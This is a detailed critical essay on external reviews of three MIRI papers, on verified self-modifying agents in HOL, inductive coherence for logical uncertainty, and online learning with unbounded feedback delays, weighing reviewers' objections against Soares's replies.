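The reviewer found that the paper lacked a case study and a working proof checker inside HOL. Self-updating programs motivated the paper, but Fallenstein and Kumar had not verified one, and the method might fail on a larger problem in ways that were hard to foresee. The reviewer thought non-experts could easily overlook the lack of a proof checker. Fallenstein and Kumar define what a valid inner proof is, but the operating system in their example would also need a program that checks whether a supposed proof is valid, and they did not appear to have built one in HOL.

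For these reasons the reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward. They wanted the next stage to focus on one specific piece of software and to show a benefit that expert programmers could appreciate even if they had never used a theorem prover. Soares, who had given the paper a 10 percent chance of a good external review, agreed with these criticisms. He added that MIRI wanted to encourage people who verify software to develop tools for programs that change themselves, and did not intend to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

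### What the two advisors said

Neither advisor felt well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit, but both offered an opinion. One liked the operating system example and thought it a natural problem. This advisor called model polymorphism a nice solution and the paper "a meaningful step forward". They wanted a survey of other possible solutions, because it was hard to tell whether this was the only one. They did not count model polymorphism as a contribution of the paper, because they believed it had not been peer reviewed. Soares replied that it had been, for a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence.

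The other advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, and said it addressed "really hard topics in logic with sophisticated tools". Given both advisors' disclaimers, their praise is not strong evidence about the quality of the proofs, but it does show that they didn't have a low opinion of the work. They had low expectations for the paper as safety research because they doubted that real AI systems would run into this obstacle at all.

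### The "easier ways out"

The advisor who called the paper MIRI's most impressive also argued that even an AI that reasoned by proving theorems could get around the obstacle more easily, and suggested two ways.

The first option was a finite chain, as in the plan that starts with 100 cardinals. The first agent has an axiom that whatever its successor proves is true, the successor has a similar axiom about the next agent, and so on to any chosen depth. The second option was to make the agent modular, so that it could freely improve some of its components as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties. The advisor knew that MIRI had considered both options and found them unsatisfying, and thought MIRI's view was reasonable. But since the problem itself seemed so improbable, the advisor felt "really unexcited" about the paper as safety research.

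Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and "quickly found that it doesn't help with this problem". He wrote that finite chains did help in a sense but missed the underlying problem. MIRI had noticed that the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference. It was not planning to run agents of this kind and stubbornly refusing to pick a large number for them. The individual symptoms were often easy to treat, he wrote, but MIRI was studying them to look for their common cause.

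This is a weak answer to the advisor's practical point. Someone building a self-improving theorem prover could choose a long chain, and it might not have to be very long. The other advisor's review links to Paul Christiano's Arbital post *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, which argues that talk of billions of self-modifications is misleading. Ten successive improvements of 30 percent make a system more than 13 times as efficient (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8). By then the system is so much better at designing AI that the original safety work is obsolete, so Christiano thinks the relevant number of changes is in the tens, in which case a chain of 100 would be more than enough.

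Soares's one sentence about modular designs is also hard to assess, because he doesn't describe what MIRI tried. Fallenstein and Kumar themselves describe a modular design that would protect the file, the one with a fixed replacement mechanism. Soares may have meant that this design avoids the hard part, which is justifying a change to the component that does the checking. That is true, but a builder might be happy to leave that component unchanged.

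His reply works better as a defence of the research topic. *Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a MIRI summer workshop, gives two examples of failures that a longer chain does not fix. In one, an agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook because its memory is full. A week later it reads the note and can infer that it once proved the theorem, but it cannot conclude that the theorem is true, because that would require it to accept its own proofs in general. A finite chain would let it accept notes from an agent with weaker axioms, but not its own.

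In the other example, an agent facing a long calculation sees an exact copy of itself in the same situation. The copy has already done the calculation and acted, and the agent knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe. The agent should save the effort and do the same, but it cannot justify doing so. Model polymorphism doesn't help here either, because it lets the agent rely on a copy's future decisions but not on the copy's decision about what to do now.

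These examples support Soares's claim that something more general is wrong with the models, and they show that the reviewed paper did not fix it. They don't show whether a better theory of self-reference would help systems that don't reason by formal proof. The advisor's lack of excitement depended on that question at least as much as on the easier workarounds.

### The follow-on project

Kumar and Fallenstein had already begun the case study that the external reviewer asked for. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $36,750 for it. In *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), Kumar proposed to build a toy model of agents that reason about their own modifications, partly to learn how hard this was and partly to encourage others to develop suitable tools. By September 2016, Soares described progress as slow because HOL needed further development first.

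In January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein presented their progress at a conference in Asilomar, California. Their slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017), describe a simulated world called Botworld, a grid in which robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. The task was to build a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design, where "safe" might mean that a particular robot survives.

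Their robot had two parts, a "suggester" and a small, trustworthy "verifier". The suggester could be arbitrarily complicated, and nobody had to trust it. It proposed an action and a proof that the action was no worse than a default. The verifier checked the proof. If the proof was valid, the robot took the proposed action, and otherwise it took the default.

They had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the robot and part of the proof that the design was correct. The library for model polymorphism was unfinished. The reflection software from the 2015 paper also scaled badly, as the external reviewer had feared. Its running time grew faster than the number of definitions it handled, and the robot's proofs needed a great many, including a complete internal copy of Botworld. According to the slides, the remaining work would take four person-years, far more than a grant of $36,750 could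 pay for. The tools the project relied on had already taken more than 25 person-years.

There is no sign that they ever finished the robot. In a 2019 interview, Kumar, who was by then working on AI safety at DeepMind, called the attempt to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. Creighton (2019) reports in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* that the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a proof and a prototype would require. This was useful because the project was meant to measure the distance between theory and implementation, but the reviewer had hoped for a demonstration. One of the supporting tools, a prover for higher-order logic called Candle, was still in progress in 2017 but was later completed, and it now has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only true theorems.

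Kumar also suggested in the interview that logical induction might offer another solution to the problem of self-reference. More recent theoretical work has also moved towards probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties over time.

Programming-language researchers still use the design that pairs an untrusted suggester with a small verifier. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates a programming system that can change the rules by which it runs programs, provided each change comes with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The system accepted a change that lets a number act as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, and rejected one that would have doubled every numerical answer. The test for accepting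 changes can also change, but only with approval from one level up, so the system still has a tower of levels. Amin expects large language models to write both the changes and the proofs. If they can, the 2017 estimate of four person-years is probably far too high today.

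## The reviews of "Inductive Coherence"

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted sensible probabilities for the results of computations that would take too long to run. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), the post that announced the paper, gives the example of an agent choosing between two standard ways of sorting a list, quicksort and mergesort. Quicksort is usually faster, but not on every list. The agent could find out which is faster on its list by running both, but it is choosing so that it doesn't have to run both. Such an agent calls for a requirement weaker than full coherence but stronger than coherence only in the limit.

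The paper defines a requirement between these two and proves that a program can meet it. Neither the two external reviewers nor the advisor whose review is public were much impressed by the result, though none reported a mathematical error.

### What inductive coherence requires

Choose a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues define an approximation scheme as a program M that takes a whole number n and a sentence φ and outputs a fraction Mₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. You can think of n as the stage the program has reached, with more work at each stage. M approximates a probability assignment P if

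Mₙ(φ) → P(φ) as n → ∞, for every sentence φ.

This looks at one sentence at a time, so M can simply wait until it has a proof. The paper's extra conditions look at endless lists of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and at the probability M gives to the nth sentence at stage n. Later sentences can be much harder to settle than earlier ones, so waiting is no longer enough. The lists must be easy to write down, which means that some program prints the nth sentence within a time polynomial in n. M is inductively coherent if, for all lists of this kind:

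1. Mₙ(⊥) → 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.
2. If T proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges to some value.
3. If T proves for every n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1.

Take the digit of π in position 10ⁿ. It is between 0 and 3, between 4 and 6, or between 7 and 9. For n = 100, anyone can write these three statements on one line, but no computer will ever calculate the digit. T nevertheless proves that exactly one of them is true. Here are three ways a program might assign probabilities at every stage n, before it has worked out the digit in position 10ⁿ:

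| 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 | Sum | Can it be coherent in the limit? | Can it be inductively coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 | Yes | No |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | Yes | Nothing in the definition obviously excludes it |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

The program in the top row can still get every individual digit right eventually, because it reaches each one at some later stage. But its three probabilities for the current position always add up to 2.97, and condition 3 requires the sum to approach 1.

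Groups of three are enough to cover groups of any size. For four statements A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is true, condition 3 gives, for large n,

M(A) + M(B) + M(C or D) ≈ 1
M(C) + M(D) + M(neither C nor D) ≈ 1
M(C or D) + M(neither C nor D) ≈ 1

where the last line uses a contradiction as the third statement. Add the first two lines, subtract the last, and the four probabilities sum to about 1. Repeating the trick gives the same result for ten statements, one for each possible digit. It doesn't make each probability approach 1/10, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect this of an inductively coherent program. The online learning paper dealt with frequencies of that kind, and MIRI later got both properties at once with logical induction.

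The definition also implies that if a program can quickly print a list of theorems, M's probabilities for them approach 1, however long the proofs are. M also becomes fully coherent in the limit, because a list may repeat the same sentence forever.

### The theorem and the algorithm

The main theorem is that, for a theory T of this kind, there is a computable M\* that satisfies all three conditions and a coherent P\* such that M\*ₙ(φ) → P\*(φ) for every sentence φ.

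The algorithm modifies one from Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), which builds a theory by drawing random sentences one at a time, with shorter sentences more likely, and discarding any that contradict those already kept. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the theory. The new version draws random programs instead. Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), the series of forum posts in which he worked out the result, explains that a program may print an endless list of sentences, which the procedure accepts or rejects as a whole.

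No program can check an endless list for contradictions, so M\* uses finite limits. At stage n it takes 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each, runs each string as a program for 2ⁿ steps, and rejects the output if proofs of length up to 2ⁿ reveal a contradiction with what it has already accepted. The probability M\*ₙ(φ) is the share of all possible random strings for which the procedure accepts φ.

In the example with π, some program prints "exactly one of these three statements is true" for every n. Its length is fixed while the number of draws doubles at each stage, so the chance of drawing it approaches 1. It prints only theorems, so the procedure accepts it once the limits are high enough to have ruled out any earlier false programs. The procedure will almost certainly also draw other short programs that print the individual statements about position 10ⁿ and their negations. It then has to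 accept exactly one of the three statements to avoid a contradiction. Almost every run therefore adds to exactly one of the three probabilities, so they sum to nearly 1, and the argument doesn't involve calculating the digit.

### The dispute over running time

Stage n uses 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ random bits, so there are 2^(4ⁿ) possible runs. A computer that tried them all would have to search for contradictions in about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases at stage 3 and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ at stage 5. This kind of running time is called doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

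Both external reviewers objected to this. One guessed that any inductively coherent program would be about as slow, and complained that the paper did not discuss the matter, which was "clearly highly relevant". The other thought that algorithms that go through all proofs would become unmanageable before giving reasonable probabilities. Garrabrant had raised a question about speed in 2015. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* asks how often an inductively coherent predictor could produce an output, but *Inductive Coherence* leaves the question out.

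Soares replied that MIRI wanted to extend ideal Bayesian reasoning to cover claims about programs, not to find practical algorithms. Uncomputable ideals like Solomonoff induction still don't show how to reason about mathematical conjectures. In that context, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which is progress. MIRI uses the same reasoning in its chess example.

This claim is fair compared with Solomonoff induction but too strong compared with Demski's paper, which had already given a program whose estimates converge to coherent probabilities. MIRI added a guarantee about the estimates before they converge. The new method may also have lost Solomonoff induction's good properties on empirical problems. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it did, though there is an acknowledged gap in the argument.

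The reply fails to answer a reviewer who wants help for reasoners with limited resources. The agent with a list to sort would have to consider more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe to avoid sorting the list twice. The definition allows this because it counts stages, not time. Garrabrant and colleagues say that computing Mₙ(φ) for a single sentence may take exponential time or worse. So although they write that M gives reasonable probabilities "before" it can run a computation, M may by then have used far more computing time than the computation would have needed.

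In effect, Soares told the reviewers that MIRI was not yet trying to help such a reasoner. That is a reasonable way to do research, but the paper's readers could hardly have guessed it, because the paper opens with the practical problems of designing numerical methods that track their own errors and deciding which simulations are worth running. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is more candid about the successor algorithm, calling it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" in the introduction.

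### The objections that got no direct reply

The reviewer who called complexity highly relevant had four more objections. This reviewer disclosed that they worked on a related topic, how to make good decisions with limited computing power. They found that general problem very interesting but the paper's model "not that useful" for it. In his reply, Soares quoted only the review's closing remarks, which described MIRI's researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had looked at two or three other MIRI papers, not very carefully, and asked readers to take part of this with a huge grain of salt. Soares answered that MIRI deliberately picked questions that don't suit the established methods of computer science, in the hope that some deep problems are neglected and not especially hard. His reply doesn't address the four objections, though the paper and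 MIRI's other writing partly answer some of them.

The reviewer did not see why these properties were the right ones, and in particular why anyone should care about condition 2, which concerns sequences in which each statement implies the next. The paper's reason is technical. At most one of the statements "this program stops at exactly step n" can be true, so their probabilities should shrink towards zero as n grows. Let ψₙ be the statement that one of the first n is true. Each ψₙ implies ψₙ₊₁, so by condition 2 the probability of ψₙ approaches a limit. The probability of the nth statement is the difference between the probabilities of ψₙ and ψₙ₋₁, so it shrinks towards zero.

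That makes condition 2 useful, but this set of conditions may still not be the right one. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that it isn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. Researchers therefore list properties that seem desirable and look for patterns and conflicts among them. The paper cites inductive coherence as one of several proposals for weakening coherence, and traces this line of work back to I. J. Good in 1950.

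The reviewer also objected that a reasoner who has to act early would use Mₙ(φ) for some small n, with no assurance that it is close to the final value. The reviewer strongly suspected, correctly, that no program could determine whether it was. Suppose a program could determine whether Mₙ(φ) was within 1/4 of its limit. You could then run M until the program confirmed that the estimate was this close. The estimate would be at least 3/4 for every theorem, whose limit is 1, and at most 1/4 for every statement that T refutes, whose limit is 0. Checking whether it was above 1/2 would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable statements, but a standard result in logic shows that no program can do this for arithmetic.

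The argument applies to every method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, so MIRI could not have fixed the problem with a better algorithm of the same kind. It could have offered weaker assurances, such as a bound on how many stages a given pattern takes to appear. The paper has none, and *Logical Induction* concedes that its convergence bounds are poor. The advisor had a similar worry about how much long-run guarantees help with safety.

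The reviewer also asked what the probabilities mean for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. M\* converges for these to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because both the statement and its negation have some chance of being drawn first. But the value depends on the programming language used for the random programs, and it's hard to see why anyone should bet according to it. Kosoy had similar doubts about statements that no bet could settle. This is the least serious objection to the paper, since Garrabrant and colleagues mainly cared about what programs output, and T can always settle that if the program finishes.

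The remaining complaint was that the scheme has no obvious place for prior beliefs. Someone who is certain of a statement can add it to T, but there is no obvious way to include 70 percent confidence in a conjecture. MIRI's researchers had thought about part of this problem. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn's write-up of a December 2013 MIRI workshop, lists properties that the participants wanted, including a quick way to approximate the effect of learning a new axiom, which inductive coherence doesn't provide.

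### A natural example: the axioms of arithmetic

The other external reviewer was milder. They were "not extremely impressed" but thought the importance of the result was largely subjective, and Soares wrote that he agreed. The reviewer would have liked concrete, natural examples in which the new algorithm gives natural probabilities and older constructions do not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness of the paper and supplied an example.

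It concerns a reasoner who starts without the axioms of Peano arithmetic and wants to find out what would follow from them. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate axiom of induction for every property that its language can express. Each says that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Soares's point is that older methods treat these axioms as independent of one another. Suppose each has probability 1/2, the value that Demski's method gives, in an example of Hahn's, to statements that no axiom constrains. Then

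Pr(the first k axioms are all true) = (1/2)ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ.

For ten axioms this is about 1 in 1,000, and for a hundred it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. As k grows it tends to zero, so the probability that all the axioms are true is exactly 0. Starting with more confidence doesn't help, because 0.99ᵏ also tends to zero. To reason from the axioms, the reasoner has to calculate

Pr(φ | axioms) = Pr(φ and axioms) / Pr(axioms) = 0/0,

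which has no value. The reasoner can never take arithmetic as given, however much evidence turns up in its favour.

Drawing programs at random solves this problem, because a short program can print all the axioms. If the program is L bits long, the procedure has a chance of at least 2⁻ᴸ of drawing it first and accepting every axiom in a single step. This lower bound may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the list of axioms gets longer, so the division works.

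The contrast with Demski's method is less sharp than Soares's reply suggests. *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* points out that, in a slightly different language, the older method could draw the single sentence "every sentence output by this program is true". If the program prints the axioms of arithmetic, that sentence also adds them all at once. The post still predicts that the two methods would behave radically differently, because the older one could just as easily draw the denial of that sentence.

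The example also isn't quite what the reviewer requested. It shows that an older method fails, but it doesn't give a natural probability for any particular statement. Hahn has an example that would have been a better test. Suppose you learn that exactly 90 of 100 unrelated statements are true. Each should then have probability 0.9. Demski's method in effect flips a fair coin for each statement it draws, until after about 20 statements it has rejected ten and has to accept all the rest. Shorter statements tend to be drawn first, so they get a probability near 0.5 for no good reason. Garrabrant and colleagues did not show that their version does better, and this was the kind of statistical pattern they said inductive coherence might miss.

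### The writing and Soares's forecast

The advisor called the paper "significantly better written than the average paper I review for conferences". The reviewer with the five objections also found it clear and thought the theorems seemed correct. The reviewer who requested examples thought it could be clearer and wanted the abstract to state the main result precisely.

The advisor also pointed out an imprecise claim in MIRI's announcement, where Soares had written that the axioms of probability force you to give probability 0 or 1 to any statement that could be deduced in principle. The advisor replied that this is true only of coherent distributions. Soares agreed, writing that you can label one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave them entirely uncorrelated, but that the resulting distribution won't help you reason about logic.

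Before the reviews, Soares gave a 60 percent chance that an external reviewer would rate the paper "meh", and 20 percent each to "good" and "bad". He expected most reviewers to find it well written and correct but to be unsure what problem it solved or what it was for. The reviews Open Philanthropy received were close to this.

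## The reviews of the online learning paper and the result that followed

Inductive coherence makes the probabilities of related statements fit together, but it doesn't make them match how often statements of a given kind turn out to be true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) addresses this second problem. It gives the example of a program that watches a physics simulator run many small environments and then has to predict where a ball will end up in an environment too large to simulate.

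Both external reviewers thought the paper's result added little, and one found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. MIRI valued the paper mainly as one of a pair, and the attempt to combine the two produced logical induction.

### Learning from forecasters

In online learning, a program makes one prediction after another and improves as the results come in. It often consults a set of forecasters, called experts. In each round, every forecaster gives a probability, the program chooses its own, and the result determines how much each of them loses. With squared error, a forecaster that gave an event probability p loses (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

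Regret compares the program with whichever forecaster turns out to have done best:

regret = (the program's total loss) − (the lowest total loss of any forecaster)

If each result arrives before the next prediction, standard methods keep regret after n rounds to about √n. Regret per round then shrinks towards zero, at about 1/√n, so in the long run the program does about as well as the best forecaster. Garrabrant and colleagues call a program consistent if its expected regret per round goes to zero.

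With delayed feedback, the program must keep predicting while it waits for earlier results. If it predicts larger and larger computations, the waits grow without limit.

Some of those computations will also be hopeless. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of questions that alternates between whether a given computer program ever stops, which no method can answer in general, and whether the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is a 7. A good predictor should recognize the questions about π and give each a probability of about 10 percent until it can calculate the digit. The paper therefore lets forecasters skip questions, and it compares two forecasters only where both make a prediction.

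The main theorem assumes that one of the forecasters is Bayes-optimal on the questions it answers. The results of those questions must, with probability 1, eventually arrive, and each forecast must have the lowest expected loss that the observations so far allow. If there is such a forecaster f, the paper's algorithm EvOp (for "eventually optimal") satisfies

|loss of EvOp on question n − loss of f on question n| → 0

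as n runs through f's questions. Nobody has to tell EvOp which forecaster is the good one. The loss must also be strongly convex, which roughly means that a forecast's expected loss rises at least as fast as the square of its distance from the best forecast. Squared error qualifies.

The theorem doesn't cover a forecaster that is merely the best available, a case Garrabrant and colleagues left to future work. It also doesn't strictly cover their own example, the digits of π, because it is about outcomes that involve chance and those digits are fixed. To apply it there, they would need to define sequences that look random to every forecaster with limited computing time, and they wrote that they knew of no satisfactory definition.

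### One coin for a whole block

To show why long delays cause trouble, Garrabrant and colleagues construct an environment in which outcomes come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One toss of a fair coin fixes every outcome in a block, and the results appear only when the block is over. (Their formula for what the program has observed gives the number of finished blocks but calls it a number of outcomes. The surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

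The program never knows anything about the current coin, so the best forecast is always 1/2. Suppose the other two forecasters are gamblers, one of which always gives heads probability 1 and the other always 0. Now a block of length L comes up heads. All the earlier blocks together contain about L/9 ≈ 0.11L rounds, so the total losses are:

| Forecaster | Loss before this block | Loss in this block | Total |
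|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | At most 0.11L | 0 | At most 0.11L |
| Always 1/2 (correct) | 0.03L | 0.25L | 0.28L |
| Always 0 | At least 0 | L | At least L |

"Always 1" is now well ahead of the correct forecaster, even if it was wrong in every earlier block. After a tails block, "always 0" is ahead for the same reason, so the lead alternates between the gamblers forever.

EvOp avoids this by counting only one prediction per wait. To compare two forecasters fᵢ and fⱼ, it finds a round where their predictions differ by more than 1/m. It then ignores everything they predict until the result of that round arrives, and only afterwards looks for another disagreement. With squared error, the score of fᵢ against fⱼ is the sum over these tests of

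(loss of fᵢ) − (loss of fⱼ) − ε/m²,

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 and a low score is good. In the coin example each block supplies one test. The correct forecaster loses 0.25 in each test and a gambler loses 0.5 on average, so a lucky block of a million rounds counts as one lucky guess. After 40 blocks the correct forecaster is ahead by about 10.

The term ε/m² is a small bonus for the forecaster whose score EvOp is calculating. It makes an optimal forecaster harder to overtake as the tests go on, so a rival can't do it through a late run of luck. A bad forecaster gets the same bonus, but each time its forecast differs from the optimal one by more than 1/m, it loses more than an extra 1/m² on average, which exceeds the bonus. EvOp makes these comparisons for all pairs and all values of m, with handicaps that keep the search finite, and copies the forecaster whose worst score is lowest.

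The method is extremely slow. Forty blocks contain about 10³⁹ rounds. Garrabrant and colleagues give a general bound on how long EvOp takes to settle, and remark that calling the bound "weak" would be an understatement.

### The gaps in the proof

The theorem depends on a lemma (Lemma 7 in the version under review, Lemma 1 in the final version) that keeps the worst score of a Bayes-optimal forecaster bounded. The proof separates each test into luck and skill. Skill gives an optimal forecaster a small average advantage over any rival that disagrees with it, and luck averages out to zero given the information available at the time of the prediction. The bonus then makes a long unlucky run too unlikely to matter.

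One of the external reviewers whose comments Open Philanthropy published did not think the proof had established this. The proof described the information at each test in a way that depended on the total number of tests, which depends on future results. If you know that more tests are coming, you may have learned something about the result of the current one, and then the luck needn't average out to zero.

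The reviewer also found that the proof applied an inequality meant for a fixed number of tests to a random number of them. This might be fixed by proving the bound for each fixed number and combining the results. The proof also assumed without argument that the successive states of information form a Markov chain, in which what happens next depends only on the current state. The reviewer suspected that all this could be repaired "with considerable effort".

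Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, published a brief technical note of clarifications, and MIRI updated the paper. According to Soares, the note confirms that the information at each test includes only what observers had seen by then, and that this information forms a Markov chain. The observations so far already determine whether a given test takes place, which resolves the worry about the future. The final version also sums the bound over every possible number of tests, much as the reviewer suggested.

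The theorem held, and the repair took less effort than the reviewer had feared. But the other external reviewer also complained of hand-waving arguments that were hard to verify, and MIRI's case for this kind of research depended on reliable mathematics. Before the reviews, Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, and neither reviewer quite did.

### Would simple averaging have worked?

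The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why Garrabrant and colleagues had ignored the simplest method in the field, the exponentially weighted average. It predicts an average of all the forecasts, giving each forecaster a weight proportional to

exp(−η × its total loss so far),

where the number η sets how strongly the method reacts to losses. The reviewer thought this should handle delays as well as anything else, and wanted an explanation if it didn't.

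Soares answered that the coin example was designed to show that the weighted average fails. He was right, as a small case shows. If η = 0.5 and the block of 100 rounds comes up heads, "always 1" has then lost at most 11, the correct forecaster 27.75 and "always 0" at least 100. The correct forecaster's weight is therefore at most exp(−0.5 × 16.75) ≈ 0.0002 times that of "always 1", and the average gives heads a probability above 0.999 in each of the next 1,000 rounds. The next coin is fair, so the average loses either almost nothing or almost 1 per round. Its expected loss is about 0.5 per round, twice that of the correct forecast.

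A smaller η only postpones the problem. Practical versions often reduce η over time, typically in proportion to 1/√n, but the gambler's lead grows in proportion to n, so the lead multiplied by η still grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues considered another patch, weighting round n in proportion to 1/n so that later rounds count less. The sum of 1/n over any one block is about 2.3, so all blocks count about equally and the correct forecaster wins. But if block k has 10^(10ᵏ) rounds instead, the sum over the block is about 2.3 × (10ᵏ − 10ᵏ⁻¹). Each block then counts ten times as much as the last, as before, and the gamblers beat the correct forecaster. A different weighting could fix that environment too, but Garrabrant and colleagues thought tailoring the weights to each environment was close to giving the program the answer in advance.

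The reviewer's complaint was partly fair, because the paper never names the exponentially weighted average and includes only a one-sentence warning that a program will have trouble if it weights forecasters by their regret.

The paper's account of earlier research was also wrong in places. The reviewer listed nine papers and theses on delayed feedback, and the paper had cited only some of them. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that earlier work, including a 2013 paper by Pooria Joulani and two colleagues, assumed bounded delays. The reviewer pointed out that the 2013 method allows unbounded delays as long as they grow more slowly than the time elapsed. In 2016 Joulani, György and Szepesvári published a more general method, which the reviewer thought might apply directly to exponentially weighted averaging. Quanrud and Khashabi had shown in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that standard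 algorithms keep regret to the order of √D, where D is the sum of all the delays.

Neither the 2013 condition nor this bound helps with the coins. Feedback on a prediction at the start of a block takes about nine times as long to arrive as the time elapsed so far. By the end of a block of length L, the delays add up to about L²/2, so √D is about 0.7L after 1.1L rounds. A bound that grows in proportion to time can't guarantee that regret per round shrinks. So the reviewer was right about the literature, but that literature left the paper's hardest case open. The final version lists Quanrud and Khashabi in its references but still says that the 2013 paper assumes bounded delays.

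The other external reviewer knew of no other paper on unbounded delays and thought the set-up was new. Given the first reviewer's list, that was mistaken. Researchers have kept working on the topic, and *Multi-agent online optimization with delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2022) extended a range of existing results to delays that may be unbounded.

### Does the correct forecaster have high regret?

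Garrabrant and colleagues used the coin example to argue that regret is a poor measure when delays are unbounded, because even the correct forecaster's regret per round doesn't go to zero. The second external reviewer disagreed, writing that regret in a random environment uses expected losses, and that in expectation the correct forecaster's regret per round should go to zero, however badly it does in a particular run.

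Whether this is right depends on the order of two steps, taking the average over coin tosses and choosing the best rival. Suppose you choose the rival first. "Always 1" has an expected loss of 0.5 per round and so does "always 0", while the correct forecaster loses 0.25. No rival has a lower expected loss, so

max over rivals of E[loss of 1/2 − loss of rival] = 0,

counting the correct forecaster among its own rivals. This quantity is usually called pseudo-regret, and it is a common measure in random environments.

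The paper's definition chooses the rival afterwards, separately for each run of the coins. Whichever way the last coin fell, one of the gamblers has just had a perfect block. The correct forecaster is then behind it by at least 0.28L − 0.11L ≈ 0.17L after n ≈ 1.11L rounds, so at the end of every block

E[max over rivals of (loss of 1/2 − loss of rival)] ≥ 0.15n.

Both sides are therefore right about their own version of regret. The reviewer seems to have misread the paper's definition but had a good point about it, since a more usual measure does pick out the correct forecaster. Simple averaging still fails in the example by that measure, because it loses about 0.25 more per round than the correct forecast indefinitely. EvOp settles on 1/2, so its pseudo-regret per round goes to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues could have made a more conventional argument by using the standard measure to show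 that the standard algorithm fails.

Soares did not reply to this objection separately. He called the review "quite good" and wrote that he agreed with pretty much all of it. But the final version still says that total and average regret are poor measures here.

### Does the main assumption give the answer away?

The advisor whose review is public had a more basic objection. A program that learns from finished computations sees mostly short ones but has to predict long ones. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift. It is a serious problem in general, but not for a well-specified model, meaning one that includes the truth among its options.

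Suppose, for example, you fit a straight line to data for small values of x and use it to make predictions for large values. The small values are enough if the true relationship is a straight line, but if it is a curve, a line that fits them well may be badly wrong for large values.

Assuming a Bayes-optimal forecaster amounts to assuming that the model is well-specified. According to the advisor, the theorem shows that a program can generalise from short computations to long ones, on the assumption that whatever predicts short ones well also predicts long ones well. The advisor called this "already obvious" at a high level. The theorem did not address what the advisor saw as the fundamental obstacles in logical uncertainty.

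This is the best criticism of the paper's significance in the three reviews, because the assumption removes most, but not all, of the difficulty of predicting large computations. In the coin example, exponentially weighted averaging fails even though the model is well-specified, since the correct forecaster is one of the three options. The usual reassurance about covariate shift in well-specified models applies only with plenty of independent data. After a billion coin rounds, the program has seen only about ten independent outcomes, and the latest one accounts for most of the data.

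The advisor knew that the outcomes weren't independent and that the theorem guaranteed an unusually strong form of convergence, but could not tell from the paper why anyone should want it. Soares replied that the goal was a strange guarantee in a non-standard setting. In notes at the end of the review, the advisor recorded a first guess at the solution, made before reading past the abstract, which was to wait for one result, update on it, and then wait for the next. The advisor wrote that it would be "pretty lame" if that was the actual algorithm. EvOp is fairly close to it, though it also has to handle results that never arrive and an infinite list of forecasters.

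The first external reviewer doubted the model for a different reason. If the learner predicts only one type of computation, enough results will eventually come in, so delays shouldn't matter. If it predicts several types, it needs some sign of each question's type, and the model seems to offer only the question's place in the sequence. Soares answered that MIRI wanted the learner to face all computations at once and find the predictable ones. He described a setup, which he acknowledged was weird, that runs every possible program in parallel and announces each result as it comes in, for instance that machine 37 stopped at time 10¹⁹ with output 1. The learner would see the machine's number, the time and the output.

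That explains why forecasters may skip questions, which had puzzled the reviewer. The coin example also answers the point about a single type of computation, since delays can mislead a learner forever if the outcomes are correlated. But the reviewer also objected that the paper assumed infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computing power while studying a problem that only arises because computing power is limited. If the list of forecasters were finite, someone would have to choose them, and for very complex calculations even the best might be poor. Soares had no specific answer beyond MIRI's general defence of starting with idealised models.

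### A couple of weeks or a day or two

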